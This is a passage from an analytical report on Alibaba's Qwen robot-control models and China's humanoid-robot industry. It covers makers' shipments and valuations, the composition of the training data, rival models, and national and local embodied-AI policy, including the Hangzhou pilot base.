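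The overlap also creates a problem that Alibaba can't easily solve with money. Qwen staff complained at the March meeting that they were short of computing power and permission to hire, while outside startups seemed able to rent Alibaba Cloud's machines without trouble. Zhou Jingren, who ran the lab, acknowledged that resources were tight. A finished training run may be cheap, but each team also needs chips for failed experiments and experienced robotics researchers to run them.

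None of the nine open robot datasets behind RobotManip comes from DAMO, Amap, Ant's robotics company or X Square. This suggests that the teams aren't part of a common plan, because they would probably then share their recordings, which are scarce. The closest link is about 500 hours from Galaxea, the startup Ant invested in, but Galaxea had made that dataset available to everyone. The teams do share some base models. For example, DAMO built RynnBrain on Qwen3-VL, the same model family that the Qwen team used for RobotNav.

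Duplication therefore better explains the models developed inside Alibaba. RobotNav and ABot-N0 do much the same job, as did the models of the two teams in Tongyi Lab. RynnBrain is a partial exception because it does a different job from RobotManip. Each unit seems to have entered robotics for its own reasons. Amap, for example, already had maps and navigation software, while Qwen had a model that could interpret images. The duplication may still work as a hedge, since Alibaba can drop the weaker models later.

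The shareholdings look more like a deliberate hedge, although there may be a simpler motive. Alibaba Cloud led the X Square round, and a startup that trains robot models needs to rent a lot of computing power. If X Square spends some of the money on Alibaba's servers, the investment helps the cloud business whether or not X Square's robots beat those that use Qwen.

The creation of Token Foundry in June gave Wu direct control of the Qwen team, which should make it easier to remove overlap within the AI labs. DAMO and Amap remain outside Token Foundry, and Wu does not control Ant. For now, a robot maker that wants to use an Alibaba model has to choose between several that weren't designed to work together, without knowing which ones Alibaba will keep developing.

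## China's humanoid-robot makers as suppliers, customers and rivals

The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The Qwen team makes models but not robot bodies, so it needs companies like these to supply machines and training data and, eventually, to use Qwen-Robot. So far they have been more useful as suppliers than as customers. Some have built on Qwen's free image-and-text models, but no humanoid maker appears to have announced that it uses Qwen-Robot, and the leading ones are developing their own control models.

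### Six makers

Estimates of humanoid shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the world total at more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports this figure alongside a count of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. IDC's total is almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). One reason may be that the firms disagree about whether a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid.

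The table uses Counterpoint's shipment estimates because they cover the most makers. They don't include Xpeng or Xiaomi, but neither can have shipped more than the fifth-placed company, Leju, which shipped 650 robots.

| Maker | Main robots | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Revenue and listing | Own control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (智元) | Yuanzheng (full-size), Lingxi (smaller), Jingling (on wheels) | About 9,700 | Almost 2 billion yuan in January–June 2026; preparing to list in Hong Kong | GO-3 Preview |
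| Unitree (宇树) | G1 humanoid, Go2 robot dog | More than 7,000 | 1.82 billion yuan in January–September 2026; listed in Shanghai | UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 |
| Galbot (银河通用) | S1, a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy loads | More than 1,100 | Doesn't appear to be listed | VLAs for factory work |
| UBTech (优必选) | Walker S | About 1,000 | About 1.27 billion yuan in January–June 2026; listed in Hong Kong | BrainNet, which coordinates groups of robots |
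| Xpeng (小鹏) | IRON | At most 650 | Carmaker; listed in New York and Hong Kong | A VLA it also uses in cars |
| Xiaomi (小米) | CyberOne | At most 650 | Phone and car maker; listed in Hong Kong | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |

AgiBot and Unitree have disputed first place before. IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025 with about 5,200 humanoids, but Unitree announced the same day that it had shipped more than 5,500, CGTN (2026) reported. Counterpoint and IDC both put AgiBot ahead for the first half of 2026, but they disagree about how many robots it shipped. IDC counted just over 8,600 and Counterpoint 9,700, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 8,400. Counterpoint's figure matches the number AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, gave in October, so the two are probably not independent.

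Peng and another former Huawei employee, Deng Taihua, founded AgiBot in February 2023. ITBear科技资讯's *智元机器人融资后估值逾600亿元 港股上市进程尚未明朗* (2026) reports revenue of 1.05 billion yuan for 2025. AgiBot took in about twice that in the first half of 2026, when it also outsold Unitree and UBTech. AgiBot is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so it is unclear whether it makes a profit.

A recent funding round valued AgiBot at more than 60 billion yuan, according to *消息称：智元完成新一轮数十亿元融资，估值超600亿元* (郑, 2026). AgiBot began preparing for a Hong Kong listing in July, but the exchange requires 120 days between a late funding round and the first day of trading, so the listing may slip to 2027. Investors have also become more selective. ITBear科技资讯 counts 33 funding rounds for Chinese embodied-AI companies in October 2026, down from 60 in September.

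UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics factories. It has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half, so it would have to deliver about 4,000 in the second to meet the target.

Xpeng and Xiaomi do not need to sell many robots yet because they earn their money from other businesses. They can also test robots in their own car factories, and their work on driver assistance has given them experience running AI models on small onboard chips.

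### Unitree's listing

Unitree went public on 19 August 2026, becoming the first humanoid-robot maker listed on a mainland Chinese stock exchange. It sold 40.45 million new shares, a tenth of the company, and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, according to Liu and Zhang's *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* (2026). Its share price has changed a lot since then. The table also draws on Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) and takes the latest price from 卢's *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (2026).

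| Date | Share price (yuan) | Value of the company (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 444.9 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 341.8 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 163 |
| 28 October, close | 695.50 | 281.5 |
| 23 November, during trading | 651.89 | 263.7 |

In late November, the shares still traded at more than four times the issue price, but about 40% below the opening price.

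The business is growing but is much smaller than these valuations suggest. Unitree made a profit of 278 million yuan on revenue of 1.70 billion yuan in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *宇树科技高开629%，总市值达4449亿* (2026). I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that humanoids brought in more than half of that revenue, overtaking robot dogs for the first time.

Unitree's revenue rose by 56% and its net profit by 271% in the first nine months of 2026. A large one-off cost for employee shares had lowered profit a year earlier, which exaggerates the increase. Excluding one-off items, profit fell by 19% to 349 million yuan. In the third quarter, net profit fell by 17% even though revenue grew by 70%, because Unitree spent three and a half times as much on research and development as a year before. The company attributes the higher spending partly to robot models and the computing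 needed to train them.

At the November price, Unitree was worth about 112 times its revenue over the previous four quarters. AgiBot's latest funding round valued it at about 15 times its revenue, assuming that revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the first. AgiBot sells more robots and has higher revenue, but its total valuation is less than a quarter of Unitree's. Unitree's record of profits may explain some of the gap, but scarcity probably explains more. Unitree sold only a tenth of its shares, and mainland investors had no other humanoid maker to buy, so its share price is a poor guide to the quality of its robots or models.

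In late October, Unitree warned investors that its shares were trading at 465 times its annual earnings, compared with an average of 38.5 times for makers of general equipment. It added that moving from laboratory demonstrations to widespread use still required better perception, steadier motion and more data.

### Who buys humanoids, and for what

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint. Another 19% went into services such as guiding visitors, 13% into factories and 5% into warehouses. Counterpoint puts total shipments at 22,000, so roughly 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses worldwide. Caixin also reports that Unitree's robots are mainly used for shows and research and are not yet used in production on a large scale.

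TechNode, by contrast, says that industrial and commercial uses account for over 70%. The two claims may be compatible, because a robot that a company rents out to dance at a shopping mall is in commercial use. Such rentals are an important source of demand in China for AgiBot's small Lingxi X2.

Some customers buy robots to record training data, often for state-backed training centres. This demand depends on the hope that robots will later be useful for more than recording data. If the models trained on the data disappoint, or if developers learn to rely on simulation and videos of people, these customers will need fewer robots.

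The deployments that AgiBot and other makers describe vary widely in how much handling they require:

- More than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and led educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, since 24 September 2026.
- 100 AgiBot robots act as shopping guides at ASDA, a British supermarket chain, and work more than ten hours a day.
- At Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, AgiBot's wheeled Jingling G2 tests the screens, sound and radio emissions of tablet computers.
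- Galbot's robots work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, and Galbot says it has completed tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL.

Robots that dance or guide shoppers have little use for a model like RobotManip. Dancing requires good balance and well-rehearsed movements, while guiding shoppers requires navigation and conversation, for which RobotNav and a general Qwen model would be a better fit. RobotManip's natural customers are factories, warehouses and research laboratories, but factories and warehouses take fewer than one in five humanoids. Most factories that want a robot to pick things up can also buy a plain robot arm, the type of hardware on which Alibaba has tested RobotManip.

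Unitree also plans to sell robots for industrial work through a joint venture with a manufacturing subsidiary of China National Petroleum, according to 胡 (2026) in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*.

AgiBot now argues that shipments are the wrong measure of the industry. In October it introduced a unit called the "Worken", which combines the number of robots in use, the hours they work without help and how efficiently they work, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). This would distinguish a robot on a production line from one in a storeroom. But AgiBot designed the measure and is testing it at its own customers' sites, so it would be more convincing if an outside organisation counted the hours.

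Shipment forecasts are a weak basis for estimating how many of these robots will need a control model. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) cited an IDC forecast of more than 510,000 humanoid shipments by 2030. Less than two months later, Gasgoo reported that IDC was forecasting over 750,000 for the same year. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 for 2026.

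### What the makers supply to Alibaba

Robot makers and research groups that publish their recordings have helped Alibaba most. The Qwen team recorded none of the demonstrations in RobotManip's main training collection itself. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* divides the collection as follows:

| Type of recording | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with one arm | 3,808 | 10% |
| Robots with two arms | 6,744 | 18% |
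| Mobile and humanoid robots | 868 | 2% |
| People using their hands | 1,933 | 5% |
| Synthetic robot recordings made from the videos of people | 24,808 | 65% |
| Total | 38,161 | 100% |

Over 3,600 of the roughly 11,400 hours of robot data behind RobotManip come from a simulator. The largest share of the real recordings, about 2,400 hours or nearly a third, comes from AgiBot World, an open dataset from AgiBot, which now has a competing model. AgiBot recorded these hours on its G1, a two-armed robot unrelated to Unitree's G1, and they cover about 200 types of task.

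The AgiBot recordings alone exceed the 868 hours for mobile and humanoid robots, so the Qwen team must have counted most of them under two-armed robots. Counting them as humanoid recordings would raise the humanoid and mobile share from 2% to about 9%. Even then, the model would have learned mostly about arms and grippers, not walking or balancing. The Qwen team left out the AgiBot recordings that used hands with fingers.

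**Turning people into robots.** The synthetic recordings start from videos that people filmed from their own point of view as they cooked, cleaned or did other tasks with their hands. Some wore Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks the joints of both hands. The Qwen team's software then turns each hand into a gripper. The thumb becomes one jaw, and a "virtual finger" between the index and middle fingers becomes the other:

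virtual finger = 0.7 · index fingertip + 0.3 · middle fingertip

The gripper's position is the midpoint between the thumb and the virtual finger, and its opening is the distance between them. Suppose the index fingertip is 8 centimetres from the thumb and the middle fingertip is 9 centimetres away in the same direction. The virtual finger, and so the gripper's opening, is then 8.3 centimetres from the thumb, and the gripper's centre is 4.15 centimetres from it.

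The software next erases the person's arms from the video and fills in the background. Since the person had no fixed base, it must then find a place where a robot could stand to make the same movements. For each type of robot, it tries a grid of positions and picks the one from which the arms can reach the most points along the path. Finally, it draws the robot into the picture, using estimates of depth to hide any part of an arm that should be behind an object. People move faster than remote-controlled robots, so the team slowed the recordings by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the source.

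Each video of a person can be converted into recordings of 15 different pairs of robot arms. This turned 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of robot recordings, an average of almost 13 versions of each hour. These versions make up two thirds of the collection. They help the model learn that the same task requires different joint movements on different robots, but they don't add any new tasks. Converting a hand into a two-jawed gripper also discards most of the finger movement, so the method is of little help for humanoids with fingered hands.

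All 15 pairs consist of ordinary robot arms, such as the Franka Panda and the UR5e, rather than complete humanoids. The physical trials of RobotManip also used arms, including an ALOHA from the Chinese manufacturer AgileX. The collection includes some recordings of Unitree's G1, but Unitree's main contribution to the suite was the Go2 robot dog on which the Qwen team tested RobotNav. No published evidence yet shows that RobotManip can control a humanoid.

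A humanoid's maker could connect RobotManip to the arms and leave balance to the maker's own software. But lifting a box changes the humanoid's centre of mass, so the arms and legs have to adjust to each other. A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't have this problem, nor does a wheeled robot with a heavy enough base.

### Users of Qwen who don't pay for it

Robot companies began using Qwen before Qwen-Robot. Unitree built UnifoLM-VLA-0, a control model published in January 2026, on Qwen2.5-VL. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 starts from the newer Qwen3-VL. X Square Robot, in which Alibaba Cloud has invested, used Qwen2.5-VL for its model WALL-OSS. Each company downloaded a model that could already interpret pictures and instructions, then trained it to produce movements.

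These companies can download Qwen without becoming paying customers, so Alibaba benefits less directly. Their engineers become familiar with its models, and a company that builds on one Qwen model may find it easier to adopt the next.

Robot makers that choose Qwen can also easily switch to another model. AgiBot's GO-1 used InternVL, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and UBTech turned to DeepSeek's R1 for a reasoning model in 2025. It isn't clear what Unitree used for its latest model.

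Adopting RobotManip would be a bigger commitment than using Qwen2.5-VL, because the maker would hand over the part of the system that decides how the robot moves. A company like Unitree, whose investors expect it to become an AI company, has little reason to do that. Smaller makers of arms and wheeled robots are more likely customers because they have fewer researchers and their machines are closer to those in RobotManip's trials.

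Unitree has left some room for outside suppliers. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, told a partner conference that the company would develop small models fitted to its hardware, both on its own and with others, according to 证券时报's *股价反弹超70%，宇树科技，上市后首份业绩出炉* (2026). Wang also plans very large computing clusters. If Unitree rents some of that capacity from Alibaba Cloud, it could become a valuable customer without using any of the three Qwen-Robot models.

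### Rival models

Unitree released its latest control model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, in September 2026, and anyone can download it. Unitree says this single model handles both tabletop and whole-body tasks and works with different hands and grippers. RobotManip has a stronger published record on arms, but Unitree's model addresses coordinating an entire humanoid, which Alibaba's June suite largely does not cover.

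Unitree set aside 2 billion yuan, about a third of the proceeds from its share sale, to develop AI models for robots. Wang said in August that models were already the company's largest area of investment in both money and staff.

AgiBot's GO-3 Preview uses one network to interpret the task, predict what will happen and produce the movement, according to 中财网's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026). Alibaba divides this work between RobotWorld and RobotManip, which can't yet work together without changes. Counterpoint regards combined models as an emerging trend and argues that they cope better with long tasks and changing surroundings. Its report is very enthusiastic about AgiBot, so its judgement of AgiBot's approach calls for some caution. Still, a small version of GO-3 has done well on simulated benchmarks. If combined models keep improving, Alibaba may have to redesign its suite.

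AgiBot plans to publish GO-3 in full by the end of 2026. It would add to the growing number of free alternatives to RobotManip, some of which come from companies with far more robots in use than Alibaba.

Tencent is probably the rival most like Alibaba. It offers robot makers a set of models and cloud tools called Tairos, which lets them choose separate parts for perception, planning and movement. Caixin reports that Tencent also owns shares in Unitree and AgiBot, and that AgiBot's other shareholders include the online retailer JD.com and the carmaker SAIC. A robot maker part-owned by Tencent may prefer Tencent's models if they are about as good as the alternatives.

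ByteDance published GR-3, a vision-language-action model with four billion parameters, in July 2025. ByteDance is one of Alibaba's largest competitors in AI, but it built its robotics model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. It tested GR-3 on a two-armed mobile robot of its own design. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent is a major seller of humanoids, so like Alibaba, both face the question of who will use their models.

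The startups Spirit AI and GigaAI show that a company doesn't need to be Alibaba's size to build a robot model. Five months before Alibaba's launch, Spirit AI achieved a better RoboChallenge result than RobotManip's, though on the easier specialist track. It also makes a wheeled humanoid, Moz1.

GigaAI, the developer of GigaBrain-0.7, has put more emphasis on world models. It trained an earlier version, GigaBrain-0, partly on data generated by a world model. Alibaba proposes the same use for RobotWorld but, unlike the smaller GigaAI, hasn't yet published evidence that it improves a robot.

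### General models against integrated makers

Alibaba's approach depends on one model being able to learn from many kinds of robot and then control all of them. AgiBot and Unitree are betting that a company does better if it makes the robot and the model together.

The main argument for a general model is that it can learn from more data. A maker's data comes mostly from its own robots, whereas a model developer can combine recordings from every maker that publishes them, along with videos of people. RobotManip succeeded on an ARX arm at tasks that only another type of robot had demonstrated, which suggests that combining data this way can work. A warehouse with robots from three makers could also use one general model instead of training and maintaining three separate systems.

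Unitree's 2 billion yuan for models is less than Alibaba's capital expenditure over four days at the September quarter's rate. Most of Alibaba's spending has nothing to do with robots, but it gives the company's researchers access to large general models that a robot maker would struggle to build. If these models can eventually control robots with little extra training, as some agents have begun to do in simulation, the robot makers' investment in specialised models could lose much of its value.

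Apple has also shown that a humanoid's control software doesn't have to come from the robot's maker. Its researchers ran their HALO system on Unitree's G1 in six real places that the robot had not mapped beforehand. 胡 reports that it averaged a 91% success rate across 360 trials of single tasks. But Apple built HALO to control a humanoid and tested it on a known machine, so the result doesn't show that one model could control every robot equally well.

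Integrated makers have an advantage because they can adapt the model and the machine to each other. If a gripper keeps dropping small parts, AgiBot can change the fingers, move a camera or retrain the model, while Alibaba can only retrain the model. The maker also knows how its motors respond when they are hot or worn, and can include this in a simulator. Such details seem to matter, since RobotManip's transfer results were worst on the arm least like the one in its demonstrations.

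Makers could also end up with more data than a general developer such as Alibaba, which has no fleet comparable to theirs. AgiBot's 100 robots at ASDA together work more than 1,000 hours a day, so in less than 12 days they work more hours than there are in all of RobotManip's robot recordings. Most of those hours are spent guiding shoppers, which is of little use for teaching a robot to handle things. Customers may also refuse to let a maker keep video from inside their buildings. But the tablet-testing robots in Nanchang repeat precise movements all day, and recordings of their mistakes would be valuable.

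Factories also have a practical reason to prefer integrated makers. If a robot stops a production line, the owner wants one company to fix it. If the robot and its model come from different suppliers, each supplier may blame the other.

For the next few years, the case for integrated makers is stronger in humanoids, especially for work that needs precise contact or whole-body coordination. Alibaba's evidence comes from robot arms, and its model still needs retraining for each new robot. But even integrated makers already use general models to interpret images and instructions. The more a robot's job consists of understanding requests and planning steps, the more of it a general model can take over.

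A fair test would run RobotManip, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 and GO-3 on the same humanoids, including some that none of the three developers had made or trained on. If RobotManip came close to a maker's model on that maker's own robot after a few dozen demonstrations, the case for integration would be much weaker. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

Even a better general model might not earn its developer much money. Unitree can give its model away because it sells the robots. If others do the same, robot makers will have several free models and can combine parts of them with their own, as Unitree has done with Qwen2.5-VL.

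## China's embodied-AI policy and the Hangzhou pilot base

China's national policy documents name embodied AI as a priority and set goals for it, but the subsidies with published amounts come mainly from cities and districts. Qwen-Robot's one documented link to this policy is in the technical reports on RobotManip and RobotNav, which thank the National Pilot Base for Embodied AI Applications, a state-controlled test centre in Hangzhou, for robots and test space. The acknowledgement shows that the Qwen team had access to a state-designated facility, but not that any government body directed or paid for the models.

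### What the national documents do

| Document | Issued by | Effect on embodied AI | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on humanoid robots, November 2023 | Industry ministry | Sets goals for research and production | No sum |
| Government Work Report, March 2025 | Premier | Names it as an industry to cultivate | Promises growing investment in future industries, without a sum |
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | State Council | Promotes smart devices and calls for national pilot bases | No sum |
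| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | Calls for it to become a new source of growth | No sum |
| Training campaign, June 2026 | Industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies | Asks for deployment plans with numerical targets | Applicants list their own investment |

In its 2023 guidance, the industry ministry told developers to begin with the robot's "brain". According to Hannas and colleagues, the ministry wanted large AI models to improve how humanoids perceive their surroundings, control their behaviour and interact with people. It also set goals of mass production by 2025 and an internationally competitive industry by 2027. Companies were not obliged to meet these goals, but they reached the first one when AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

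The Government Work Report is the premier's annual speech to the legislature, and local officials read it as a list of what the leadership wants. The 2025 report listed embodied AI alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. Hannas and colleagues note that about ten provinces and municipalities included embodied AI or intelligent robots in their own work reports. The 2026 national report again called for developing the industry, according to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics trade newspaper.

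The "AI Plus" plan covers the whole economy. It calls for smart devices, including intelligent robots, and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It contributed more practically to robotics by calling for national pilot bases where companies can test uses of AI. The base in Hangzhou is the only one for embodied AI.

The Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, so it should influence budgets for longer than a single work report would. But Xinhua's *China launches national vocational training ground for embodied robots in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that the plan describes embodied AI as a future industry, which suggests that planners don't expect large returns yet.

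National research money comes through less prominent calls for applications. In July 2024, the industry ministry invited applications for 16 groups of research projects, one of them on intelligent robots. In January 2025, the National Natural Science Foundation issued a call that included decision-making by embodied agents. These calls offer money for particular projects, whereas the documents in the table are mainly instructions to other officials about what to support.

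**Standards.** An official grading guide from October 2024 ranks embodied systems by intelligence. Its highest level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A standards committee that the ministry set up at the end of 2025 handles more practical work. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names a ministry official, Xie Shaofeng, as chairman. The deputy chairmen include Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui.

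The most useful standard for a model developer would be a common format for recording robot movements. It would save other developers the work the Qwen team put into designing its own. Two of the companies best placed to shape such a format also make models that compete with RobotManip.

**The 2026 campaign.** The June campaign is the most specific of the national measures. It asks local authorities and state-owned companies to find real workplaces for humanoids and robot dogs, and to form groups of users, robot makers and suppliers for each one. The official planning template, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, gives an example from a factory that tests battery packs. Workers there plug in connectors that carry several hundred volts, and a humanoid is supposed to take over. It would have to:

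- identify connectors, cables and sockets correctly at least 98% of the time
- position the plug to within 0.5 millimetres and 0.5 degrees
- finish each plugging or unplugging operation within 15 seconds
- succeed at least 99% of the time

The template also has a space for a November 2026 deployment target, which is ten robots in the example. Another space is for the supplier of the control model, so a company like Alibaba could take part without making robots.

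RobotManip's published results are well short of this standard. Even in Alibaba's own laboratory, it failed about one attempt in nine and never succeeded in inserting a screw, a task similar to plugging in a connector. A factory could train the model on many more examples of one connector, but would still have to cut the failure rate to one in a hundred.

The campaign leaves much of the cost to the participants. On Shanghai's application form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版*, applicants state the total investment and how much the lead organisation and its partners will contribute. The form also instructs applicants to alter the workplace as little as possible and reuse existing equipment. This favours robots that can work in rooms designed for people, but a company might find it cheaper to redesign the workstation for an ordinary robot arm.

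### Why the leadership wants embodied AI

*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the policy mainly to Xi Jinping's preference for the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and essential services. Party historians treat the 2008 financial crisis as a warning against relying too much on finance and digital platforms. The paper argues that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the party probably concluded that Chinese AI was mature enough to move into factories and other physical work.

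They identify five goals. The first is to raise productivity while growth is slow, and the second is to make up for a shrinking labour force or help care for older people. The third is military. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, expects embodied AI to lead to weapons that can make their own decisions and so keep working when an enemy jams their communications. The fourth is to make other countries dependent on Chinese robots, as many already are on Chinese solar panels. The fifth is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI).

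Hannas and colleagues treat AGI as much more central. Many of the Chinese scientists they quote believe that a robot can learn directly from the world, while a language model learns only from people's descriptions of it. For example, a language model can be trained on text saying that a full bucket is heavier than an empty one, but a robot can lift both, measure the difference and immediately check its prediction. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University and other prominent researchers think AI needs this kind of experience to reach human-level intelligence.

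Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has made a similar argument. Hannas and colleagues quote him as predicting that models will keep improving through feedback from the physical world until they surpass humans. Wu therefore had a reason, independent of government policy, to develop robot models.

The economic explanation fits the official documents better. The Work Report and the Five-Year Plan discuss embodied AI as an industry and a source of growth, while most of the claims about AGI come from scientists, some of whom lead laboratories that benefit from the policy. The grading guide is an exception, but the top level of a technical standard is weak evidence of the leadership's main goal. Hannas and colleagues themselves caution that putting AI in a body won't automatically produce AGI and that the research may simply lead to more useful robots.

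In 2026, general-purpose agents successfully controlled simulated robots, which also weakened the claim that AI must learn through a body. But the agents were weak at precise work, and this suggests that experience with real objects may matter more for manual skill than for general intelligence.

Both studies also describe obstacles. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list China's limited access to advanced chips, which the American export rules of November 2026 could make worse. They also note that China imports many of its precise force sensors. Robots need these sensors for jobs like the battery test, because a camera can't measure how hard the plug presses against the socket.

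Data is another weakness. China has more factories than any other country, but developers often can't get recordings from them, and some industry leaders want the government to open datasets held by its agencies and state-owned companies. Hannas and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how well Chinese robots transfer skills from simulators to real workplaces. The Hangzhou base is meant to help with both problems.

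### Shanghai's subsidies

The central government has left much of the experimenting to local governments. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare this with the special economic zones of the 1980s, where a few cities tried market reforms before the rest of the country. Beijing has focused on chips for robots, Shanghai on components, Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete humanoids, and Hubei on smart cars. Beijing has also set up a 15-year, 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, while Shanghai's fund for embodied AI began with 560 million yuan.

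Shanghai's plan, valid from 28 July 2025 to 27 July 2028, shows what a local government offers an individual company. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025) is an official translation. The last column of the table shows how much a company would have to spend or sell to receive the maximum.

| What Shanghai supports | Share covered | Maximum (million yuan) | Needed for the maximum (million yuan) |
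|---|---|---|---|
| Research on key technologies | Up to 30% | 50 per project | 167 |
| Shared platforms, such as test sites | Up to 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Projects that put robots to work | Up to 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Sale or lease of robots | Up to 5% of the contract | 5 | 100 |
| Computing vouchers | Not stated | 40 a year | – |
| Data vouchers | Not stated | 5 a year | – |

Shanghai also offers up to 5 million yuan for outstanding open-source projects and up to 1 million for companies that lead work on a standard.

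The subsidies leave buyers to pay most of the cost of robots. A warehouse that spent 3 million yuan on a robot project could receive at most 600,000, so it would still lose money if the robots didn't work. Making buyers pay most of the cost is a sensible way to limit waste, but the reward for sales gives makers a reason to sign contracts whether or not customers end up using the machines.

The limit on computing vouchers is eight times the limit on data vouchers, even though recordings of robots at work are scarcer than computing. One reason may be that a company can easily spend 40 million yuan on computing, but few suppliers could sell it that much useful robot data. Data projects can also apply for the larger research subsidies.

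If companies can spend computing vouchers at Alibaba Cloud, some of the subsidy will become Alibaba's revenue. But the plan doesn't list the eligible providers, and it gives a central role to the city's own computing platforms. The plan also supports robot makers in Shanghai that work with foundation model developers on motion control, which is what RobotManip does.

Shanghai may already have helped Alibaba in another way, through AgiBot World, an open dataset from the local company AgiBot. The dataset supplied nearly a third of the real robot recordings behind RobotManip. *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) presents it as one of the results of the city's policy focus. But AgiBot published the dataset before the plan took effect, so the new subsidies can't have paid for it, and the city may be claiming more credit than it deserves.

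The city wants 100 leading companies, 100 uses for robots, 100 internationally competitive products and annual output of more than 50 billion yuan by 2027. Beijing's plan for the same period sets targets of 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. Targets like these encourage officials to attract as many companies as possible, including ones that make much the same products as companies in the next city.

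Official figures also make the industry's size hard to judge. Xinhua puts the 2025 output of Hangzhou's embodied-AI companies at 106.8 billion yuan. *Zhejiang Daily*'s *机器人进厂入户，如何实现关键一跃* (2026) gives only 70.7 billion for the robot industry in all of Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou. The city must be using a much broader definition. *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, the 2025 draft of Hangzhou's regulation on embodied robots, counts components, software, data services and related industries that grow because of robots.

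### The warning about similar companies

On 27 November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid-robot companies, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research.

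Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer had raised the same concern three days earlier, comparing humanoids with electric cars. Provinces competed to support their own carmakers, which led to waste and far more factories than the market needed, but also produced some of the world's leading electric-car companies. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer doubt that local governments can afford such support again, because many have borrowed heavily over the past decade.

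The NDRC promised to set up ways for companies to enter and leave the industry, support research on core technologies, and build shared facilities for training and pilot tests. No published rule appears to limit the number of humanoid makers. The number of funding rounds fell sharply in October 2026, so investors have probably done more than regulators to slow new entrants. Regulators have also helped Unitree, a market leader, raise money. The Shanghai exchange approved its share sale in 73 days, the fastest review of the year at that point, according to the Sina Finance article *宇树科技豪华股东阵容 头部机构齐聚* (2026).

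Progress on shared facilities has been much faster. In January 2026, Beijing opened a platform for humanoids, which the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes as five floors of production lines. The platform helps developers move from prototype to manufacturing. The Hangzhou base, which opened in May, deals with the later problem of whether a finished robot can do a useful job.

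The shared facilities may start to duplicate one another. In October 2026, Hangzhou's Qiantang district signed an agreement with Unitree and three other partners for a second test site in the city. According to *Hangzhou Daily*'s *钱塘具身智能生态何以成形？* (2026), the site will cover about 4,200 square metres and offer robots, simulation, testing and certification to small developers. The district hopes to open it before the 2027 Spring Festival.

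Qiantang has a good case for its own site because robots could train near the district's large car factories, which might buy them. At one of these factories, Geely finishes a car every 90 seconds. But the site's services overlap heavily with those of the national base, and Unitree supplies robots to both. Qiantang also offers its own vouchers, worth up to 100 million yuan a year for computing and 50 million for data across the district.

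### How robots train at the Hangzhou base

The National Pilot Base for Embodied AI Applications opened on 16 May 2026 in Hangzhou's Binjiang district. It began with more than 130 robots in over 30 mock workplaces, including shops, a dark mine tunnel, and sites for inspecting power lines and picking fruit. By late July it had more than 140 robots and over 40 workplaces.

Some companies had started work there long before the opening. Xinhua's *China's robot school gets down to business* (2026) reports that one had been training robots in a mock restaurant kitchen since November 2025. The robots take an order, fetch ingredients, fry a dish in three to four minutes, serve it and collect the plates.

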